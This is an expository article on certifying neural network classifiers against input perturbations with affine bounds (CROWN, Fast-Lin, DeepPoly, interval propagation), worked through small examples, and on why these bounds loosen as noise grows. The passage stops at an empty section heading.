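# Affine bounds on classifier margins for certifying robustness, and why they become loose at large noise levels

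## Margins, noise and what a certificate guarantees

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. Small changes to the input, sometimes too small for a person to see, can change the class. A robustness certificate is a proof that a given kind of change to a given input will never, or only rarely, change the class. Many methods build this proof by replacing the network with an affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) that never overestimates how safe the decision is. Such bounds take little computation and work well for small changes, but they often prove nothing for large ones, even when the classifier is safe.

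### Scores and margins

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) breaks ties in favor of the lowest-numbered class. The network computes the scores in layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. The most studied activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

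Robustness depends only on the differences between class scores. Let c be the class the network predicts for the original input x₀, and let t be a rival class. The margin function is m(x) = f_c(x) − f_t(x), the score of the predicted class minus the score of the rival. While the margin is positive, c scores higher than t. A ten-class network has nine such margins at each input, and a full certificate has to cover all nine.

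A network with a single input is small enough to work out by hand:

m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x), with x₀ = 0.

Both ReLUs output 0 to the left of −1, and the margin is 1. The margin rises with slope one between −1 and 0, then stays at 2. No input changes this network's decision, so any failure to certify it is due to the certification method.

### The perturbation set

The perturbation set contains the inputs that a certificate covers, usually all points within radius r of x₀. Its shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. In the l∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the set is a cube and each coordinate can change by up to r regardless of the others. In the l2 norm, distance is Euclidean, so the set is a ball and the squared changes to the coordinates can sum to at most r².

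CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that allows l∞ changes of r = 1/255 to these images. If colours run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, every number can move one level up or down, which is too little to see. Counting whole levels only, the set of allowed images still has about 3^3072 members, a number with 1,466 digits. The corners of this set lie at a Euclidean distance of √3072/255 ≈ 0.22 from the original image, about 55 times the radius r. An l2 ball of radius 1/255 is far smaller, since moving a single colour value by one level already reaches its boundary.

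Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ can move an input any distance, not just within a ball, though long distances are very unlikely. The noise level is therefore r for bounded noise and σ for Gaussian noise.

### Three guarantees

The worst-case guarantee is that m(x) > 0 for every x in the perturbation set. No point in the set changes the label.

The probabilistic guarantee concerns a random input X drawn from a stated noise distribution around x₀. It requires m(X) > 0 with probability at least 1 − ε, so noise changes the label with probability at most ε. With several rival classes, the probability that any margin fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, so with nine margins it is enough for each to fail with probability at most ε/9. The probability here is taken over noise around one fixed input, though some other work defines it differently. For example, *Should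 We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) controls the chance of wrongly approving a non-robust input across future data.

Methods that randomly sample the noise add a further uncertainty, because the samples may miss the region of noise that causes misclassification. They therefore guarantee the probabilistic statement only with confidence 1 − δ. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, the certificate allows up to one in a thousand noisy inputs to be misclassified, and the procedure issues a false certificate in at most one run in a hundred thousand. Reducing δ makes false certificates rarer but does not lower the error rate that ε permits.

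*Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) treats the worst-case guarantee as the special case in which both the tolerance and the failure chance are zero. This is correct for a continuous margin if the noise can reach every part of the perturbation set. A worst-case claim can also come with a confidence level. *Robust Privacy* (2026) notes that randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, certifies a whole ball around the input, but only up to a failure probability that the user chooses.

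A classifier facing an adversary needs a worst-case guarantee. If one point in a billion changes the label, random noise will almost never hit it, but an attacker can search for it. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, give data quantisation, input preprocessing and environmental background noise as examples of random perturbation. For these, it is usually natural to ask for a guarantee that allows a small error rate. Anderson and Sojoudi (2021), in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, argue that worst-case analysis is too conservative for random noise, that high-probability certificates may fail completely against an adversary, and that the two settings need distinct methods.

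According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), training for the stronger, worst-case guarantee can also reduce accuracy on clean inputs and require arbitrarily many examples, while for some classes of problems probabilistic robustness needs no more examples than ordinary learning. But the probabilistic guarantee holds only for the assumed noise distribution, so a certificate for Gaussian pixel noise does not cover mud on the lens. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that the assumed distribution does not always fit real applications.

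### Two gaps

Three numbers describe how safe a decision is at a given noise level. Provided the noise stays inside the perturbation set, they always come in this order:

- the provable minimum, which is the lowest value that an affine lower bound takes on the set;
- the true minimum of the margin on the set;
- the probabilistic robustness level, which is the largest value that the margin reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − ε.

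The provable minimum is at most the true minimum, because the affine function lies below the margin everywhere in the set. The probabilistic robustness level is at least the true minimum, because the margin is at least the true minimum with probability one. Anderson and Sojoudi define the same three levels, but their approximate level can come from any simplified description of the network's outputs, not only an affine one.

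The relaxation gap is the distance from the provable minimum up to the true minimum, and it measures what the method loses by simplifying the network. The risk gap is the distance from the true minimum up to the probabilistic robustness level, and it measures how much safer the decision looks when we ignore the worst ε of the noise.

The small network shows that either gap can occur without the other. In the table below, x is uniform between −r and r, and ε is 0.1. A common method for computing affine bounds gives this network a provable minimum of 2 − r at every radius.

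| Radius r | Provable minimum | True minimum | Probabilistic robustness level | Relaxation gap | Risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Up to r = 1, the affine bound is exact and can be improved on only by tolerating some risk. At r = 3, a third of the noise falls to the left of −1, where the margin equals its minimum, so ignoring the worst tenth of the noise does not raise that minimum. The affine bound, however, falls to −1, so it cannot certify the decision. Its certified radius, the largest radius at which it can prove the decision safe, is 2, although the decision is safe at every radius.

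The risk gap is modest with one input but can be very large with thousands. Suppose the margin on a CIFAR-10 image were affine, with weights of equal size a on all 3,072 numbers. The worst perturbation in the l∞ ball moves every number in the harmful direction and lowers the margin by 3,072·a·r. Under independent uniform noise, most of the changes cancel. Each number contributes a variance of a²r²/3, so the total change has a standard deviation of a·r·√(3072/3) = 32·a·r. The loss exceeded with probability ε = 0.001 is about 3.1 standard deviations, or 99·a·r, which is roughly 3% of the worst case. None of this difference comes from relaxation, since an affine bound on an affine margin is exact. In an earlier preprint, *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) also single out linear classifiers as the case where the affine step loses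 nothing.

A tighter bound or an exact computation shrinks the relaxation gap but does not change the risk gap. Benefiting from the risk gap requires information about the noise distribution and a willingness to accept some errors.

### Why the true minimum is hard to compute

Affine bounds are useful because ReLUs make the margin's true minimum hard to find. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, with output 0. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the margin is affine on the corresponding region, and linear programming finds its minimum there quickly. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested its verifier on prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. The algorithm avoids most of them in practice by splitting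 a neuron into its two cases only when it has to.

Katz and colleagues also gave a proof that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves the problem quickly in every case. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the proof. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so the difficulty does not depend on depth.

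Approximation does not remove the difficulty either. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Minimising a margin is the same kind of task with the sign reversed, so a fast bound with guaranteed tightness on every network is unlikely. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed that the hardness does not always depend on exact weights. Under a standard complexity assumption, some hard networks stay hard after small random noise is added to every weight.

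These results all concern the hardest networks that someone could construct, and Soltanalian says that typical trained networks need not be among them. Verification does work better in practice than the theory suggests. The winner of the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN, combines affine bounds with branch and bound, a search that divides the problem into cases and bounds each case separately. The competition's networks range from a few hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. Still, simple methods leave many cases unresolved. To build the CIFAR-10 benchmark with r = 1/255, its proposers discarded every image on which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a misclassified point and every image that a basic affine bound could easily certify. They then drew 100 of the remaining images for each of two networks, as Ladner and colleagues report.

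Methods that must scale therefore often compute only a lower bound on the margin. The decision is safe if this bound is positive, but may be safe or unsafe if it is negative.

### The claim that affine bounds suit only the worst case

Anderson and Sojoudi object to applying affine bounds to random noise. They criticize DeepPAC, which uses random samples to fit an affine approximation to the margin. They call this approximation "a worst-case analysis technique from the adversarial robustness literature" and report that its bounds become loose as the noise grows. In the longer version of their article, a technical report of the same title, they explain that an affine function can no longer closely fit the nonlinear margin over a larger input set. They make a similar criticism of PROVEN, which bounds the margin by affine functions and then applies the noise distribution to them.

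The objection conflates two reasons a bound can be loose. An affine function may fit a nonlinear margin badly, or the method may guard against inputs that the noise almost never produces. Both effects appear in the technical report's results for two small digit classifiers. The affine bound certifies average radii of 0.027 and 0.022, while exact computation puts the nearest misclassified input at about 0.07, and this gap comes from the relaxation. Sampling certifies radii above 0.1 at ε = 0.001, and this further increase comes from accepting some risk. However, those affine bounds hold at every point of the perturbation set, whereas DeepPAC's fitted function has to hold only for most of the noise. DeepPAC's function is therefore not a worst-case bound in the same sense, and the digit experiment alone cannot show that it loosens for the same reasons.

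## Building an affine lower bound on the margin

The layers of a ReLU network are affine, and only the activation functions between them are nonlinear. The usual way to get an affine lower bound is therefore to keep the layers as they are and enclose each activation function between two straight lines. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) call these methods linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, or LiRPA. Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly are well-known versions that differ mainly in how they choose the lower line.

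### How far each neuron's input can move

Let z be the input to a neuron's activation function. The algorithm requires pre-activation bounds on z, which are numbers l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every x in the perturbation set.

The range of each ReLU's input is easy to find in the first layer, where z = w·x + b. If each coordinate of x can change by up to r, as in the l∞ norm, then z can change by up to r times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and it reaches both extremes. In the running example, m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x), the first ReLU's input lies between 1 − r and 1 + r, and the second's lies between −r and r.

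A ReLU with l ≥ 0 passes its input through everywhere in the set, and one with u ≤ 0 always outputs 0. Both are affine on the set, so the algorithm represents them exactly. It approximates only the unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u. In the example, the second ReLU is unstable at every radius, and the first is unstable only when r > 1.

Neurons in deeper layers receive a nonlinear function of x, and finding their exact range can be as hard as the original problem. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Fast-Lin, instead works through the network layer by layer. It treats each neuron in the second layer as the output of a shorter network, bounds it from below and above with the steps that follow, and uses the results as l and u when bounding the third layer. These limits are valid but can be wider than the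 exact range, and any excess width loosens the lines in later layers.

### Two lines around a ReLU

For an unstable neuron, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph on the interval, from (l, 0) to (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

No valid upper line can be lower than this one anywhere on the interval, because it already touches the graph at both ends. The choice of lower line is less clear. Any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 works:

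ReLU(z) ≥ αz.

For negative z the line is at or below 0, and for positive z it is at or below z. The lines with slopes 0 and 1 are the extreme cases, and together with the upper line they enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph.

A linear program can use both lower lines at once, but the fast methods keep only one. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) explain why in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. If a sum contains p ReLUs with positive coefficients and each has two lower lines, there are 2^p ways to combine them into a lower bound on the sum, which is more than a million for p = 20.

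### Substituting from the margin back to the input

The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the outputs of the final hidden layer, so the margin is a weighted sum of the same outputs:

m = c₁·ReLU(z₁) + … + cₙ·ReLU(zₙ) + constant.

To bound this sum from below, the algorithm replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. The sum can't increase, because this underestimates the outputs that are added and overestimates those that are subtracted.

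The result is affine in the z's. Each z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the algorithm substitutes these sums and collects the coefficients of each earlier neuron. This gives a sum of the same form, one layer closer to the input. The algorithm then chooses lines again according to the signs of the new coefficients, and repeats these steps until it reaches the input. No activation functions remain there, and the sum is the affine lower bound a·x + d.

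The running example needs only one round. ReLU(x) has the coefficient −1, so it gets its upper line. With l = −r and u = r, this is (x + r)/2. ReLU(x+1) has the coefficient +1. Up to r = 1 it is always active and equals x + 1 exactly. For larger r it needs a lower line, and CROWN chooses slope 1, which again gives x + 1. The bound is therefore the same at every radius:

m(x) ≥ 1 + (x + 1) − (x + r)/2 = 2 + x/2 − r/2.

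The variable x has coefficient 1 through the first ReLU and −1/2 through the second, and these partly cancel. Bounding each neuron separately would miss this cancellation.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the deeper case with a network that has two inputs, both between −1 and 1, and two hidden layers. The first hidden layer receives z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both range from −2 to 2. The second receives z₃ = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). The two class scores are ReLU(z₃) + ReLU(z₄) + 1 and ReLU(z₄).

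Substituting the upper lines for the first layer gives z₃ ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2, so z₃ is at most 3. Adding the largest output of each neuron would give a looser bound of 4. DeepPoly uses slope 0 for the lower lines here, which gives z₃ ≥ 0.

The example also shows why the algorithm should start from the margin rather than from the two scores. DeepPoly finds that the first score is at least 1 and the second at most 2, which guarantees only that the margin is at least −1. But ReLU(z₄) appears in both scores, so it cancels in the margin, leaving ReLU(z₃) + 1. Since z₃ is never negative, the margin is at least 1 and the decision is safe.

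### The minimum over the perturbation set

The algorithm now has to minimise a·x + d over all x within distance r of x₀. Moving away from x₀ can lower a·x by at most r times the dual norm of a, and some point in the set achieves this. The provable minimum is therefore

a·x₀ + d − r‖a‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

for a perturbation set in the lp norm. For l∞ perturbations, ‖a‖q is the sum of the absolute coefficients. For l2 it is the Euclidean length, and for l1 the largest absolute coefficient. With a = (3, −4) and r = 0.1, the margin's lower bound falls by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. In the running example a = 1/2 and d = 2 − r/2, so the minimum is 2 − r/2 − r/2 = 2 − r.

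The same formula gives l and u for the hidden neurons, and the shape of the perturbation set affects the calculation only through this formula. Handling another kind of perturbation therefore only requires solving this minimisation again. In *FOCUSBRANCH*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who may change up to k pixels by any amount. The minimum is then the value at x₀ minus the k largest reductions that single pixels can cause. For k = 5 and a 28 × 28 image, this covers about 2.4 × 10¹² choices of pixels without listing them. The bounds are too loose when k is large, so Deng and colleagues split the perturbation set into smaller parts. Xu and colleagues treat the replacement of words by synonyms similarly, using dynamic programming for the last step.

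### Finding the certified radius

We can't find the certified radius by setting the formula to zero and solving it as a linear equation in r, because a and d also depend on r. A larger radius widens the interval from l to u for each neuron, which changes the slopes of the lines and everything computed from them. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) therefore search by bisection in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, the paper that introduced CROWN. They pick a radius, recompute all the bounds and check whether the minimum is positive. If it is, they try a larger radius, and otherwise a smaller one. Starting from an interval of length 4, ten checks locate the threshold to within 0.004.

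Any radius that passes the check is certified, and so are all smaller radii. The search may miss a larger valid radius, because failure at one radius does not strictly rule out success at a larger one. CROWN's lower slope can jump between 0 and 1 as a deeper neuron's limits shift, and the final bound can jump with it.

### Choosing the lower line

Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, α = u/(u − l). The lower and upper bounds on any neuron therefore share the coefficients a and differ only in the constant d, so one backward pass computes both. Weng and colleagues chose this slope to save computation, and found that their layer-by-layer procedure is the same as one that Wong and Kolter had derived from the dual of a linear program.

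CROWN allows the two slopes to differ. Its rule is α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. The aim is to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is

(αl² + (1 − α)u²)/2.

This expression is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. For neurons in the first layer, the midpoint of l and u is the neuron's input at x₀, so CROWN's rule extends the neuron's state at the original input, active or inactive, to the whole perturbation set.

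DeepPoly applies the same rule but breaks ties the other way, with slope 0 when u = |l|. Papers do not always use the names consistently. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes the parallel line as a common choice in CROWN, whereas Zhang and colleagues present it as the choice in Fast-Lin, a special case of their more general framework.

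The choice of slope at a tie can change the provable margin. The network from Singh and colleagues has two ties, since z₁ and z₂ both range from −2 to 2. CROWN sets both lower slopes to 1, which gives z₃ ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≥ −2. The neuron that receives z₃ now appears unstable, CROWN gives it slope 1 as well, and the provable margin is 1 + 2x₁ ≥ −1. DeepPoly, with slope 0, proved a margin of 1. Fast-Lin uses slopes of 1/2, which give z₃ ≥ x₁ ≥ −1. Its next slope is 3/4, so the provable margin is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

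### Interval propagation

The simplest alternative does without lines. Interval propagation carries only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron from the input forwards. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store the limits of each layer as a vector of midpoints μ and a vector of half-widths ρ. A layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

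μ′ = Wμ + b and ρ′ = |W|ρ,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. An increasing activation function then simply applies to both limits. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

Interval propagation takes little compute because it does not track how neurons depend on each other. In the running example, ReLU(x+1) is smallest at x = −r and ReLU(x) is largest at x = r. Interval propagation combines these two values as if both could occur at the same x, which gives a minimum of 1 + max(0, 1 − r) − r, and this reaches 0 at r = 1.

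Interval propagation is not always the weakest method. Its lower bound on a ReLU's output is never below 0, whereas a lower line with positive slope can be. On the network from Singh and colleagues, interval propagation proves a margin of 1 if it also starts from the difference of the scores. Gowal and colleagues recommend this step because merging the last layer into the margin removes one source of slack.

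Training can also make up for much of the crudeness of interval bounds. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to keep their interval bounds favourable, and raised the radius slowly from 0 to stabilise training. On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits at an l∞ radius of 0.3, they cut the verified error from 19.32% to 8.05%. Verified error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that an exact solver fails to certify within its time limit. The bounds of an ordinary network are usually much looser, so this result is little evidence that interval bounds can certify a network that someone else has already trained.

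### The running example at larger radii

For r above 1, Fast-Lin and CROWN give different bounds on the running example. The first ReLU has l = 1 − r and u = 1 + r, so Fast-Lin's lower slope is (1 + r)/(2r). The affine bound is

m(x) ≥ 1 + (1 + r)(x + 1)/(2r) − (x + r)/2.

The coefficient of x is 1/(2r), so the bound is again smallest at x = −r, where it equals 1 + (1 − r²)/(2r). This minimum reaches zero at r = 1 + √2, about 2.41. DeepPoly gives the same values as CROWN here because the only tie is at the second ReLU, whose lower line does not enter the bound.

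| Radius r | True minimum | CROWN | Fast-Lin | Interval propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −0.33 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | −0.88 | −3 |
| Certified up to | every radius | 2 | about 2.41 | 1 |

Fast-Lin gives a tighter bound than CROWN at every radius above 1, even though CROWN's lower line fits the neuron better by area, the measure CROWN uses to choose it. At r = 3, the first ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 4. The area between the ReLU and the lower line is 2 for CROWN and 4 for Fast-Lin. But both affine bounds reach their minimum at x = −3, where this ReLU's input is −2 and its true output is 0. At that point, CROWN's line is 2 too low and Fast-Lin's is 1.33 too low. The second ReLU's upper line is exact there, so these errors account for the whole relaxation gap.

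CROWN's rule minimises the area of each neuron's relaxation, but this may not give the best final bound. Area weights errors equally across the interval, while the certificate depends on the error at the point where the affine function is lowest. That point depends on the other neurons, so no rule based only on l and u can always choose the best slope. Later methods instead optimise the slopes to tighten the bound on the margin.

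### Results on trained networks

CROWN's rule usually does better than Fast-Lin's on larger trained networks. Zhang and colleagues compared average certified radii over 100 test images, each against one randomly chosen rival class. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN's radii were 19% to 21% larger than Fast-Lin's, depending on the norm. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network of the same width, they were 26% larger. CROWN took roughly twice as long. Because these are averages, Fast-Lin can still do better in individual cases, as it does in the running example.

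Even the better radii are small. For the CIFAR-10 network, CROWN's average l∞ radius was 0.00169, less than half of one colour level (1/255).

Weng and colleagues also measured how much Fast-Lin loses by keeping a single lower line, using MNIST networks small enough for Reluplex, the exact verifier from the previous section. With two layers of 20 neurons, Fast-Lin certified an average l∞ radius of 0.0309. The strongest linear programming method reached 0.0319, and the true distance to the nearest misclassified input was 0.0777. Most of the loss therefore comes from replacing the ReLUs with a convex region, and very little from simplifying that region further. The simplification loses more in the l2 norm, where Fast-Lin certified 0.628 and linear programming 0.918.

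Computing the exact radius was infeasible for wider networks, so Weng and colleagues compared the radius certified by Fast-Lin with the smallest perturbation that an attack could find. The true radius lies between the two. With 1,024 neurons per layer, the certified and attack l∞ radii were 0.031 and 0.129 for two layers, 0.022 and 0.148 for three, and 0.008 and 0.130 for four. From two layers to four, the certified radius falls to about a quarter while the attack radius hardly changes. CROWN uses a better rule for the lower line but raises the four-layer certified radius only to 0.010, which recovers little of the loss from adding layers.

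### Sigmoid and tanh

The method also works for smooth activation functions, provided each can be bounded by a line above and a line below. Sigmoid and tanh both curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If l and u are both positive, the chord between the endpoints is a valid lower line and any tangent is a valid upper line. If both are negative, the chord is the upper line and any tangent is a valid lower line.

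When the interval contains 0, CROWN draws its lower line through the right endpoint and tangent to the curve at a point left of 0, and its upper line through the left endpoint and tangent at a point right of 0. It finds the tangent points by binary search, and if one would lie outside the interval, it uses the chord instead. Zhang and colleagues report about 20% more computing time than for ReLU.

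DeepPoly avoids the search. On such an interval, it draws the lower line through the curve's left endpoint and the upper line through its right endpoint, and gives both lines the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. This is faster but can give much looser bounds. For tanh between −1 and 1, CROWN's lower line is at most 0.11 below the curve, while DeepPoly's is 0.68 below it at the right end.

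### Cost and current tools

The last backward pass, from one margin to the input, carries a single row of coefficients through m layers of n neurons. This takes on the order of mn² operations, about as many as running the network once. Most of the computation goes into the pre-activation bounds, because every hidden neuron needs its own backward pass. Zhang and colleagues give the total as on the order of m²n³ operations. For seven layers of 1,024 neurons, that is several thousand times as many as running the network once.

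Affine bounds take far less time to compute than alternatives such as linear programming. On a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin took 0.13 seconds per image for the l2 norm, while linear programming took 195 seconds. Fast-Lin's certified radius was 16% smaller. CROWN computed bounds for networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

Early implementations covered only particular architectures. Xu and colleagues generalised the procedure to any network that can be written as a graph of basic operations, including image classifiers with skip connections and Transformers. Working back from the output, the algorithm sums the coefficients that reach a neuron along every path before continuing past it towards the input. Their software library, auto_LiRPA, derives the bounds automatically from a model's code, much as standard libraries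 derive gradients. It also has a forward mode, which carries affine bounds from the input towards the output.

The competition-winning verifier α,β-CROWN builds on this library. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it also won the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. It runs the backward pass on graphics processors and uses the affine bounds inside its branch-and-bound search, so a loose first bound slows verification but does not necessarily make it fail. MATLAB users have had an interface to it since the R2026a release, according to MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

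The formulas above are valid for exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding errors remain a weak point of fast implementations. Singh and colleagues point out that Fast-Lin ignores these errors and can in principle certify an unsafe decision, and they designed DeepPoly to account for them. The problem was worse for Song and colleagues, who ran the algorithm under a cryptographic protocol that hides the network from the image's owner and the image from the network's owner. The certificate depends only on the sign of the bound, and they note that errors accumulate over the backward pass and can flip that sign when the bound is close to zero.

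## Why the affine bound loosens as the noise grows

An affine bound on a ReLU network becomes loose only when neurons become unstable. At a small enough radius, usually no neuron is unstable, so the bound is exact. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for linear programming relaxations of networks with one hidden layer. If we cut the perturbation set wherever a ReLU switches state, no neuron is unstable inside any piece, and the relaxation error disappears. The running example needs only two cuts, at x = −1 and x = 0, but n neurons can require up to 2ⁿ pieces.

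### The slack of one neuron

If a first-layer neuron's input is z₀ at the original image, an l∞ perturbation of radius r can change that input by up to h = r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the neuron's absolute weights. The input then lies between l = z₀ − h and u = z₀ + h, so the neuron becomes unstable once h exceeds |z₀|.

The upper line is furthest above the ReLU at the bend, z = 0, by

−ul/(u − l) = (h² − z₀²)/(2h).

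This distance is the neuron's slack. It is zero until h reaches |z₀|, then grows and approaches h/2. For z₀ = 1, the slack is 0 at h = 1, 0.75 at h = 2 and 2.4 at h = 5.

The lower line has an error too. The error of Fast-Lin's parallel line is largest at both ends of the interval, where it equals the slack. CROWN's line matches the ReLU on one side of the bend, but at the far end of the other side its error reaches h − |z₀|, which is up to twice the slack.

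The slack is only an upper limit on how much the upper line loses. In the running example, m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x), the second ReLU has z₀ = 0 and a slack of r/2 at every radius. The bound is still exact up to r = 1, because its minimum is at x = −r, where the upper line touches the ReLU. The first ReLU has z₀ = 1 and becomes unstable when r exceeds 1. Fast-Lin's relaxation gap is then (r² − 1)/(2r), which is exactly this neuron's slack.

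### From one neuron to many

Different neurons become unstable at different radii, so the total slack grows differently from the slack of any one neuron. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, studies a neuron without a constant term when x₀ comes from a standard normal distribution. The value z₀ is then also normal, with standard deviation ‖w‖₂. Let t = h/‖w‖₂ be the noise in units of this standard deviation. Tang proves that the average error of the parallel lower line is at least

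‖w‖₂(Φ(t) − ½)(t − 1/t),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. This expression is positive only for t > 1. Adding the term ‖w‖₂φ(t), where φ is the normal density, gives the exact average, which is positive at every noise level.

| Noise t | Share of neurons unstable | Average slack, in units of ‖w‖₂ | Increase over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.017 | |
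| 0.5 | 38% | 0.065 | 3.9 times |
| 1 | 68% | 0.24 | 3.7 times |
| 2 | 95% | 0.77 | 3.2 times |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 1.88 | 2.4 times |
| 8 | nearly 100% | 3.94 | 2.1 times |

At low noise, doubling the radius roughly doubles both the number of unstable neurons and their average slack, so the total slack roughly quadruples. Once nearly every neuron is unstable, only the average slack keeps growing, so doubling the radius roughly doubles the total. The bound on a large network therefore tends to fall faster than linearly at first and almost linearly later.

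How soon this happens depends on how the weights are spread. Since t = r‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, a neuron with a single nonzero weight has t = r, and one with d equal weights has t = r√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55, and with equal weights t reaches 1 at a radius of 0.018. This estimate is rough because the pixels of real images are correlated and do not follow a standard normal distribution. For l2 perturbations, h equals r‖w‖₂, so the factor √d drops out.

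### How slack compounds across layers

Slack in one layer widens the computed limits on the next. Suppose a further layer feeds m(x) − 0.5 into another ReLU. The margin in the running example always lies between 1 and 2, so this neuron is always active. But at r = 2, CROWN's bounds on the margin are 0 and 3. The new neuron's computed input range is then −0.5 to 2.5, so CROWN treats the neuron as unstable and gives it a slack of 0.42. At r = 3, the computed range is −1.5 to 3.5 and the slack is 1.05.

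*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) counts the neurons that interval propagation wrongly marks as unstable, using an exact verifier as the reference. On an MNIST network at r = 0.1, simple interval propagation and the verifier both find an average of 61.1 unstable neurons in the first layer. Simple interval propagation overcounts by 1.7% in the second layer and by 120.5% in the third, where it finds 70.0 instead of 31.7. A better interval method still overcounts by 36.8% in the third layer.

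Affine bounds keep dependencies between neurons that interval bounds discard, but they lose some of these dependencies at unstable neurons. In the running example, both ReLUs are active for positive x, and x cancels out of the margin. CROWN bounds the two ReLUs with lines of slopes 1 and ½, so a term x/2 remains, and its range grows with r.

Treating neurons separately also ignores limits on their joint behaviour. Suppose the inputs of n ReLUs lie in an l2 ball of radius ρ around 0. Any one input can reach ρ, but they cannot all do so at once. If the margin subtracts all n outputs, separate upper lines lower the bound's constant term by nρ/2. Accounting for the ball while keeping the same slopes reduces this loss to √n·ρ/2. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) proves that this factor of √n is the largest possible loss for such a layer.

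Tang gives a general upper limit on the relaxation gap for networks with Fast-Lin's parallel lines. It is the sum of every unstable neuron's slack, each multiplied by the absolute value of that neuron's coefficient in the backward pass. Because of the absolute values, errors from different neurons never cancel in this limit. It can be well above the actual gap. For the running example at r = 3, the limit is 1.5 + 1.33 = 2.83, while Fast-Lin's gap is 1.33.

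Two training experiments support this account. In *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) ranked neurons by the width of their input interval times the size of their outgoing weights, a product closely related to the terms in Tang's sum. They replaced highly ranked unstable ReLUs with linear functions, which need no relaxation, and certified robustness improved. In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) penalised wide intervals, unstable neurons and the relaxation gap during training. For networks used in optimisation problems, this cut exact solving times by a factor of up to 10,000.

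### Unstable neurons measured against the radius

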